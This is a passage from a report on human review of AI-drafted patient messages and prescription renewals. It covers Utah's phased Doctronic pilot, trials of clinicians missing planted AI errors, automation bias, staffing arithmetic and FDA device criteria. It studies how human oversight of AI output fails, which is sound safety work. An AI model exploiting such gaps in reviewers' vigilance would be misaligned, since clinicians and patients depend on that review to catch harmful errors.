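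Reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 g-AMIE cases and made them worse in 13. Raters also thought that reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. However, reviewers consistently corrected invented details and added advice on when to seek urgent care. Some of their edits served purposes the ratings didn't measure, such as billing.

Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full consultation by text, but the consultation time came from an earlier study. Reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

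Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. Vedadi and colleagues warn that the study doesn't show how the human groups would perform in practice, since nobody had trained them to question patients while withholding advice. The reviewers had no special training either. The scenarios had known answers and deliberately included difficult conditions, so the percentages don't predict performance with ordinary patients.

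The most useful idea for the twelve clinics is to separate asking questions from giving advice. An assistant built this way could ask the dizzy patient whether she had fallen, even if the model never received the telephone note, and leave the decision about the tablet to a clinician. It would also be a different product from a drafting tool, and the committee would need to approve its new intended use.

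### Utah's planned move from approval to audit

Utah is testing a plan to reduce human review in steps. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for state residents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms. For 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, the state's licensing division will not enforce certain rules against AI renewals that follow the agreement. Either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

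The system may renew only medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a medicine or change a treatment plan. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the list covers 190 common medicines and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The software then checks a national prescription database and refers uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctronic must report every month how often its doctors agree with the system.

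In its reply to critics, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) sets out three phases:

- In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
- In the second, the system issues the renewal and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards.
- In the third, clinicians check a random sample.

The company must show consistent safety before each move. Accounts differ on how many cases that takes. Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, describes a first phase of 250 patients and a second of 1,000, while Becker's Hospital Review reports 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The difference is large, because 250 patients across 190 medicines averages little more than one patient per medicine. Even 250 faultless renewals in one class would not rule out a failure rate of up to 1.2% in that class, by the rule of three.

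TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results after five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% to physicians, who thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious.

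Out of 1,000 requests, the system would therefore recommend about 720 renewals, and a physician would want to hold about 65 of them. Under random sampling, nearly all of those 65 would go to the pharmacy without anyone asking for the missing result. Many of these renewals would probably be harmless. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate risk". It also mentioned an outside test that found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack. Still, a 91% agreement rate is a reason to find out which tests the physicians wanted, and to make the system request them, before dropping prior approval.

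The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard of the agreement only after it took effect, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state declined, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors still reviewed every renewal and that the company expected to automate renewals soon. Five AI specialists oversee the programme, and none of them is a doctor.

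Utah's sequence is sensible, and the twelve clinics could adapt it for appointment messages. They should write down the criteria for changing phases in advance, including the number of cases needed for each message type, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement, and the result that would require them to go back a phase.

### What a reviewer needs

Whatever oversight the law requires, a reviewer's signature protects patients only if the reviewer can find an error and act on it, which requires five things.

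The reviewer needs information beyond the assistant's summary. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether renewals should depend on access to the record held by the patient's usual doctor. A physician who sees only what the chatbot collected can check its reasoning but can't easily discover what the patient forgot to mention.

The reviewer has to be competent both in the subject of the draft and in reviewing. A nurse may handle most replies about side effects but need the pharmacist for a question about two interacting heart drugs. Google's reviewers had a median of 12 years' experience and still worsened more diagnoses than they improved. The clinics should therefore let reviewers practise before launch on old messages with known errors.

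The reviewer also needs enough time, even on the busiest day. An average workload doesn't show whether one nurse has twice the usual queue on a Monday.

A nurse has the authority to refuse a draft if she can discard it without giving a reason or damaging her record. A manager who praises high approval rates weakens that authority, even if the policy allows every nurse to reject drafts.

Finally, the workflow has to give reviewers a way to handle a case when they don't approve the AI's draft. In interviews, Google's reviewers said they wanted more flexible ways to escalate a case or contact the patient. A clinic nurse who distrusts a draft needs time to write her own reply, an available phone line to call the patient and a doctor she can ask, because otherwise approving the draft is the easiest way to clear the queue.

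### Staffing the 400 drafts

The clinics can convert the time required into a staffing figure. All the numbers in this table are invented, and the group should replace them with timings from its own rehearsal.

| Message type | Drafts a day | Minutes per review | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 100 | 1 | 1 h 40 min |
| Repeat prescriptions | 140 | 1.5 | 3 h 30 min |
| Results a clinician has reviewed | 100 | 2.5 | 4 h 10 min |
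| Possible side effects | 60 | 4 | 4 h |
| Total | 400 | 2 on average | 13 h 20 min |

The first reading of each message takes 30 seconds, which adds 3 hours 20 minutes. The total is 16 hours 40 minutes a day, or about 83 minutes per clinic. If a nurse can spend six hours a day on messages, the group needs nearly three full-time nurses. The side-effect replies are 15% of the drafts but take 30% of the review time, so allowing two minutes for every draft would give the riskiest messages half the time they need.

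Reviewers will reject some drafts, which this estimate ignores. Suppose the nurse takes three minutes to write a reply by hand after the first reading, and 20 seconds to reject a draft. Each draft she uses saves one minute on average, while each one she rejects adds 20 seconds because she still has to write the reply. The assistant saves time only if she uses more than a quarter of the drafts.

If staff used 15% of the drafts, roughly the rate in the Stanford study, they would save 60 minutes on the 60 drafts they used and lose 113 minutes on the 340 they rejected, a net loss of 53 minutes a day. The clinics could reduce this loss by requesting drafts only for the message types in which nurses usually keep them. Until they know which types those are, they should staff the launch as if the assistant saved no time.

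## How well clinicians catch an assistant's errors

The invented group has set aside 13 hours and 20 minutes of staff time a day for reviewing drafts, on the assumption that a nurse's review makes an imperfect assistant safe enough. That depends on what share of wrong drafts reviewers notice and correct, which the clinics don't yet know. Several research teams have estimated something close to this share by planting errors in an AI system's output and counting how many of them clinicians miss.

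### Portal replies with planted errors

The closest match to the clinics' plan is a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025 and summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary-care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington read 18 patient messages with AI drafts, edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained factual mistakes or harmful omissions.

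On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Four faulty drafts is a small sample, and other mistakes might have been easier to spot. However, more than one in five of the drafts the physicians saw contained an error, a far higher rate than a nurse would encounter with any product the clinics would consider buying.

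In live pilots, by contrast, clinicians edited nearly every draft they used, but editing a draft doesn't necessarily mean checking it for errors. Guo and colleagues note that the drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians write themselves, so some of the editing may have been cutting. The dizzy patient's nurse could shorten her draft, make the tone warmer and correct the greeting, and still send it without a question about falls.

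Physicians may spend longer editing an AI-drafted reply to a patient than they would have spent writing it, researchers concluded in work described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). They analyzed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care physicians, using a tool they built to compare AI replies with real ones. Sarah Preum, a co-author, said, "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." If she is right, reviewers have to supply the clinical thinking themselves while reading a draft that looks finished.

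### Wrong advice to trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, ChatGPT's recommendations.

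Half the physicians received GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to three of the six recommendations. Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in then scored the physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Result | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
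|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the altered cases, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

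Automation bias may not account for the whole 14-point gap. The comparison group had good advice, which probably raised its scores, and the trial had no group without access to ChatGPT. The gap therefore combines the loss of correct advice with the influence of wrong advice, and the trial can't separate the two. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. But physicians with 20 hours of training still fell well short of catching every error, and few deployers will offer their staff that much.

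### When a citation seems to support the answer

Vendors often address this concern by showing sources so that clinicians can verify the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard with questions about skin disease. Their assistant, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook, answers from what it finds and lists the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own answer.

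Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. The changes were beneficial on average, but a patient whose correct diagnosis was overturned was worse off for the consultation.

To see how the physicians treated good and bad advice, Chanda and colleagues used two rates:

- Relative AI reliance covers decisions in which the physician was wrong at first and the assistant was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to the right answer.
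- Relative self-reliance covers decisions in which the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer.

AI reliance and self-reliance should both be as near to 100% as possible. A physician who accepts everything the assistant says scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who ignores it scores the reverse. Penda's clinicians erred in the second way when they left many valid red warnings unresolved. The physicians in the skin study scored 64.3% on AI reliance (110 of 171 decisions) and 64.6% on self-reliance (31 of 48), so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

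The picture changes once the decisions are split by what the physician thought of the sources.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When no source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians almost always kept their own correct one. When a source did seem to support it, they kept their correct answer in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%, 95% interval 17.2% to 52.6%) and gave it up in the other 15. The samples are small. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and those it had already persuaded may have rated them generously.

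Trusting the sources was reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. In the remaining 7% of the supported questions, CORA was wrong because a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Bokov and colleagues describe similar results for explanations. In one experiment, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In another, written explanations made physicians agree more often with the suggested diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

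This complicates the clinics' review screen, which shows the chart entries the model received beside each draft. Suppose the draft tells the dizzy patient that her tablet is working well, and beside it is a normal blood-pressure reading from her last visit. The reading is genuine and on topic, but it was taken while she was sitting down and doesn't show whether she faints when she stands up. The clinics should still show the entries, since a nurse can't check a draft without them. They could also list what the model did not receive and, for replies about side effects, ask the nurse to mark the entry that justifies the advice. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing similar designs, such as a warning when the search found little, or a label that distinguishes a source that proves the answer from one that only matches its subject.

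### Time pressure

Busy reviewers will have less time than physicians in most experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) varied the time allowed, though with an image tool rather than a language model. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round they judged half the images under a time limit.

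The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. The experts also gave the AI's figure more weight when time was short.

Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a manager can't find the reviewers most at risk by asking who feels unsure. We don't know how far these findings apply to text, because a hurried pathologist can move an estimate part of the way towards a wrong number, while a hurried nurse who reads half a message may miss the one sentence that matters.

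The 7% can't be compared with the figures from the skin study, because rates of automation bias depend heavily on the denominator. Physicians in that study changed a right answer to follow wrong advice 17 times. That was 2.3% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 decisions in which it could have happened. A vendor could truthfully quote the smaller figure, so the clinics should ask how often reviewers failed when the assistant was wrong.

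### Loss of skill

The experiments so far last an hour or two, but the clinics plan to use their assistant for years. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, warns of deskilling, a gradual decline in people's ability to do a task without the machine. It also points to the generation effect, the tendency to remember what we produce ourselves better than what we only read. A clinician who signs a note that software wrote may recall less about the patient at the next visit.

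The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. In a 2025 study of centres in Poland, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced a tool that highlights possible growths on a screen in real time. Doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the decline. Spotting a growth is also a different skill from judging an assistant's answer about medication.

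If nurses' skills did decline in the same way, their review of the drafts would weaken too. A nurse knows to ask about falls partly because she has written many replies about dizziness. Staff who use only about 15% of the drafts will still write most replies themselves, so this risk is minor in the first months. It would grow if the drafts improved enough that nurses kept nearly all of them.

### Accuracy cues

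Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations, and the rest also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to indicate roughly how often to expect mistakes. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, yellow or green light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

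The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). A gain at the lower end of that range would hardly justify adding the cues. The physicians saw both cues together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. The rating for each case seems more likely to have helped, since a physician can't use a general accuracy figure to work out which of the six cases to distrust.

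If all three models make the same mistake, a wrong draft gets a green light, which, like a citation, gives the nurse one more reason to trust it. A light that is often red on sound drafts would create the same problem of false alerts as in the calculation for the clinics' checker. The clinics could ask the vendor for such a rating, which would add about 1,200 model requests a day. They could test it on the drafts from their own acceptance test before any nurse relied on it.

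### Forming an opinion first

Another proposal is to have clinicians commit to a view before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 US physicians, nearly all of them in internal medicine, and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's analysis of the case before writing their own, and the other group wrote theirs first. The AI then produced a table of where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

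Physicians who saw the AI first averaged 85%. Those who started with conventional resources averaged 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap much below 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

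This casts some doubt on the idea that the clinics' nurses should note what a reply must cover before they read the draft. But Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's answers, so the trial didn't test how well physicians catch them. The AI alone scored 87% on average, so a physician who anchored on its answer would usually anchor on a good one. Committing to an answer first should help most when the AI is wrong, and few of these cases would have shown that benefit. Consulting the AI still did some harm. Among physicians who saw its answer second, scores on the most important decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

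The trial also exposed a fault in the procedure that the clinics can avoid. Physicians who went first pasted their own answers into the AI, and its supposedly independent analysis then tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. Such agreement does not independently confirm the physician's diagnoses. If the clinics keep the nurse's note, the software should not send it to the model, because her "falls? don't stop suddenly" is useful as a check only if the draft was written without it.

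### How many wrong drafts get through

The clinics can now estimate how many wrong replies would reach patients:

Errors reaching patients = drafts × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose an assistant drafts 400 replies a day, 2% of them are wrong, and the nurses who review them catch 60% of the errors (these rates are invented). Then 400 × 0.02 × 0.40, or 3.2, wrong replies get through each day. If the vendor supplies a better model that makes half as many errors, but the nurses come to trust it and catch only 20% of them, the number that get through is 400 × 0.01 × 0.80, which is still 3.2 a day. The clinics would probably also be much more confident in the replies.

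| Case | Wrong drafts a day | Share caught | Reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 60% | 3.2 |
| Better model, same vigilance | 4 | 60% | 1.6 |
| Better model, less vigilance | 4 | 20% | 3.2 |
| First model, share caught as in the Biro simulation | 8 | 33% | 5.3 |
| Better model, no review | 4 | 0% | 4.0 |

The fall from 60% to 20% is an assumption, but people do tend to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails, according to AHRQ. At a 2% error rate, a nurse who reviews 33 drafts a day would see a wrong one about every day and a half. At 1%, she would see one about every three days, after about 100 correct ones.

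The last two rows are less favorable to review. If reviewers catch only a third of errors, as the physicians in the portal simulation did, halving the model's error rate removes more errors than the entire review does. More generally, whenever reviewers catch less than half of errors, a model that makes half as many is an improvement even if reviewers then catch none. A group in that position should work on the software's chart selection and fixed safety text before reminding nurses to be careful.

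The formula counts a discarded draft as a caught one. If nurses used only 15% of drafts and discarded wrong ones no more often than sound ones, they would keep 1.2 of the 8 wrong drafts a day. They would still catch 60% of those and send about 0.5. That number would be low mostly because nurses used so few of the assistant's drafts.

In the rehearsal before launch, the clinics should measure what share of errors their own reviewers catch by planting errors of the kinds listed in the hazard log. If reviewers caught 30 of 50, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%. At those rates, they would miss between 2.1 and 4.3 of the first model's wrong replies a day. Omissions should be counted separately, because a nurse who catches every wrong dose may still overlook most of the questions a reply should have asked.

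### What a written case leaves out

Nearly all this evidence comes from people working on prepared material, which distorts the results in both directions. Reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in the experiments, for two reasons. Participants who know that researchers are watching probably read more carefully than they would at the end of a shift. Planted errors are also much more common than real ones, which gives reviewers more reason to stay alert.

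For other reasons, clinicians might catch more errors in practice than in these studies. The physicians in the studies had never met the patients and couldn't phone them, whereas a nurse who doubts a draft can call the patient and ask whether she has fallen. In the skin study, the physicians were also told not to consult colleagues or textbooks. In all of these studies, no real person would suffer if the physicians were wrong.

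Researchers who use vignettes also decide in advance what counts as success. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when the AI is useful to clinicians. A clinician who ignores a correct suggestion because she had already thought of it is neither a success nor a failure of reliance, and a poor draft may still help her if it leads her to check the chart. None of these experiments followed patients, so they can't show how many of the missed errors would have led to harm.

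### Whether the review is worth having

Some results suggest that a clinician's review adds little to a strong model's answers or even makes them worse. This argument began with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 50 physicians. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' scores, while the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who used conventional resources. Two of the 2026 studies found the same ordering.

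| Study | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated from the published counts) |

The gap between the last two columns was not statistically significant in the diagnostic trial. In the skin study, physicians would have gained about 5 points by accepting every answer from CORA. Google's reviewers worsened more of g-AMIE's diagnoses than they improved. If this pattern held for portal replies, the clinics' nurses would together spend more than 13 hours a day making good drafts slightly worse.

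Bokov and colleagues report that meta-analyses from 2026 find better diagnostic results, on average, for clinicians with a language model than for clinicians without one, though the size of the benefit varies and publication bias is a substantial risk. This supports giving clinicians an assistant, but it doesn't show whether the assistant performs better with a clinician than alone.

The first reason to keep the reviewer is that they may know context the model lacks. A written case contains the facts needed to solve it, and the model reads all of them. "AI alone" scored 87% in a setting like this, where someone had already collected the history. In the clinics, a patient's fall may be recorded in a telephone note that the software left out, or known only to the nurse who took the call. AHRQ sees the clinician's contribution as judgement and awareness of context, so when a study puts all the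 context on the page, the reviewer has almost nothing to add.

Context also includes what the patient wants. AHRQ recommends that teams of patients, clinicians and AI agree on goals that reflect the priorities of patients and their families. For the dizzy patient, changing the tablet and waiting a week could both be medically sound, and the better choice may depend on whether she lives alone and how much she fears another stroke. A model can be designed to collect this information from her, but a drafting tool that writes one reply doesn't collect it.

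Having a clinician approve each reply also provides accountability. If a reply does harm, the patient can question the clinician who approved it, and that clinician can explain the decision, apologise and change what happens next. This benefit doesn't depend on the clinician being good at finding errors, but holding her accountable is unfair when she isn't in a position to find them. The portal simulation strengthens Yang and Xu's argument that responsibility can't rest on individual vigilance, because an organisation that knows its reviewers miss two-thirds of faulty drafts can't reasonably blame a nurse for missing one.

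Of the reasons for human review, patient consent is the hardest to remove with a better model. Pew's survey found American adults far more open to AI explaining lab results if a human did a final review. If patients have accepted drafted replies on the understanding that a nurse checks them, clinics break the main condition of that agreement when nurses approve drafts unread, even if every reply is correct. Clinics could send unreviewed replies for some purposes, but only if patients agreed to them first.

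The sceptics are probably right that a second reading is a poor way to find mistakes in fluent text. But they have not shown that portal replies would be as safe without one, because their evidence comes from cases in which the model already had the facts. The clinics should therefore use software to check for errors it can find, such as a wrong dose, a mismatched chart or missing warning-sign text, and have nurses focus on what the record may not contain. That is a reason to review the 60 daily drafts about side effects thoroughly and the 100 about appointments lightly. Nurses would probably catch more errors if the side-effect screen had a box with the question "What do you know about this patient that the draft doesn't mention?" instead of a button marked "Approve".

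## Deciding whether device and AI law applies

Having a nurse read each draft also affects the tool's legal status. American law exempts some software from medical-device regulation partly because a clinician can check its advice, and the same software without the clinician would usually be a device. The rules depend on what the maker intends each function to do, so the same language model can be used in both regulated and unregulated products. For example, if a vendor builds three products on one model, the one that rewords appointment reminders is office software, the one that suggests treatments to doctors may be exempt, and the one that tells patients whether to go to hospital is a medical device.

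Marketing can also change whether device law applies to a product. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that one new feature or claim can change the regulatory analysis even if the technology stays the same. If the clinics' vendor started advertising that its drafting tool detects drug reactions, it would be selling a diagnostic function.

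Most duties under device law fall on the maker. The clinics still need to decide provisionally whether device and AI law applies to the tool, because the answer determines what evidence the vendor ought to hold. They could also create a regulated function themselves by rewriting the tool's instructions. Counsel should confirm the provisional answer.

### The four US criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of that exemption. It is a non-binding guidance document, published on January 6 and reissued with a small correction on January 29. Software must meet all four of the exemption's criteria to qualify, and the guidance explains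 each with examples.

Under the first criterion, the software must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing. Any picture the software processes for a medical purpose counts as a medical image, including a patient's phone photo of a rash. Patients attach photos to portal messages, so the clinics' vendor should confirm that the model never receives them. A pattern means repeated measurements. One blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is not. FDA gives no cut-off between the two. In its examples, software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings fails this criterion, while software that analyses daily readings fails only on other grounds. The dizzy patient's two weeks of daily blood-pressure readings would therefore probably be acceptable.

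The second criterion concerns the information the software uses. Patient information qualifies if it relates to the patient's care, as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries do. General medical knowledge should come from guidelines, peer-reviewed studies, drug labels or similarly verified sources. A tool that retrieves guidelines and answers from them meets this criterion more easily than one that relies on its training data.

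To meet the third criterion, the software must support a health professional's decision without directing or replacing it. Software that offers a ranked list of treatments meets this criterion, but software that gives a specific instruction generally does not. The professional must hold a licence, registration or certificate to provide care, which includes the clinics' registered nurses but not their receptionists.

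The fourth criterion is that the professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. FDA recommends that makers state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and note any that are missing. Makers may use other methods that achieve the same result.

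One of FDA's examples is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It meets the first three criteria but is still a device because the doctor can't tell which facts it took from the record, whether its training and test data were independent, or what drove the recommendation.

### What changed from 2022

Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that FDA was regulating software that Congress had exempted. Senator Bill Cassidy complained in a 2024 letter, published by the Senate HELP Committee, that the guidance ignored the statute. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb warned that the guidance could keep advanced tools out of health records, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

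The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 guidance seemed to require a list of options even when only one made clinical sense. FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements in that situation if the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, FDA does not expect makers to register a product or submit it for review before sale (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

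Lawyers disagree about what this change means. The law firm Cooley writes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that software giving a single recommendation can now count as "non-device". Another firm, Covington, holds that FDA has kept its reading of the statute but chosen not to enforce it. Covington's account fits the text better, because FDA still says that a specific directive fails the third criterion. The distinction affects how long a buyer can rely on a product's status. Only Congress can remove the statutory exemption, but FDA can end its enforcement discretion at any time, as Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out. Covington also notes that FDA doesn't define when only one option is "clinically appropriate".

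FDA regulates risk scores less strictly than before. It would not enforce device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The same software would be a regulated device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

FDA now considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead of the third, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also considers automation bias there, which includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. FDA says this bias increases in urgent situations. Both factors were removed only from the third criterion, although Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) describes the change without that limit. Covington concludes that FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions is the same.

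Cooley objects that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004, and that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. The citation is thin, but newer trials with language models support the concern about automation bias. The pathology experiment only partly supports the claim that urgency makes the bias worse.

FDA also asks for less technical explanation than before. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, a summary of the software's method now needs only enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. Sumant Ranji, who directs the CODEX centre at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that FDA had significantly relaxed its oversight, but Covington sees no fundamental shift toward deregulation.

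### What FDA has issued since

On August 18, 2026, FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change policy. FDA invited comments until October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500, offering competing advice.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a proposal to judge risk on two scales. One runs from software that gives information to software that acts alone, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Makers would first test the finished product on benchmarks, then confirm its performance by methods such as silent running or a prospective study. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

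FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle whether the clinics' tool is a device. FDA accepts that some or all current uses of generative AI in healthcare may fall outside its focus but doesn't say which, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. FDA also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts among legal experts about FDA's power over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

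Congress might act first. On October 29, Cassidy released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which would set up risk-based review of software devices and let third parties review the low- and moderate-risk ones. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) notes that Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of the year, so the clinics shouldn't plan around his bill.

### Five cases under the US criteria

A drafted portal reply is the hardest case to classify because FDA gives no example of one. Replies about appointments are administrative and fall outside device law. But a draft that tells the dizzy patient to keep taking her tablet until she has spoken to the clinic recommends treatment. The vendor can argue that the software advises the nurse, who sees the draft first and can change it. A sceptical lawyer would reply that the text is written for the patient, and that software advising patients is a device.

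The vendor has the better argument as long as the nurse makes the decision, since many of FDA's examples depend on a professional who reviews, revises and finalises the output. But the draft offers a single course of action, so it would qualify for enforcement discretion only if no other advice were clinically appropriate, and dizziness often has several reasonable responses. The clinics should record the status of side-effect replies as uncertain and ask for the vendor's reasoning in writing. If the vendor advertises replies that nurses can send without reading, its argument becomes much weaker.

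A note summary is usually not a device. FDA lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that meet the third criterion. It also extends enforcement discretion to software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and proposes a diagnosis for the radiologist to finalise, if the software doesn't analyse the image itself. Ambient documentation needs a similar limit, because turning a recorded conversation into text is different from analysing the sound of a patient's cough to diagnose bronchitis, which FDA treats as a device function. Covington thinks it's still unclear which documentation tools are devices, partly because FDA has called some of them administrative.

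A checker that flags diagnostic errors could contain both exempt and regulated functions. FDA does not plan to enforce device rules against software that gives a clinician a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. Ranji expects ranked lists of this kind to generally escape device regulation. A checker like Penda's would be close to this kind of software when it suggests another explanation for a patient's long-standing cough. If it opened a red window to warn of a possible heart attack, it would resemble software that FDA classes as a device because it informs urgent decisions. FDA would then assess the regulated function within the larger product. This gives makers an incentive to leave out the most important warnings, since doing so is one way to avoid regulation.

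An urgent sepsis warning is a device, even if it goes only to doctors and draws only on ordinary chart entries. FDA uses sepsis as an example of a life-threatening condition for which an alarm fails the third or fourth criterion. Lawyers dispute the reasoning more than the result. Covington complains that FDA has never defined "time-critical", and the 24-hour cardiovascular example is the closest thing to a threshold.

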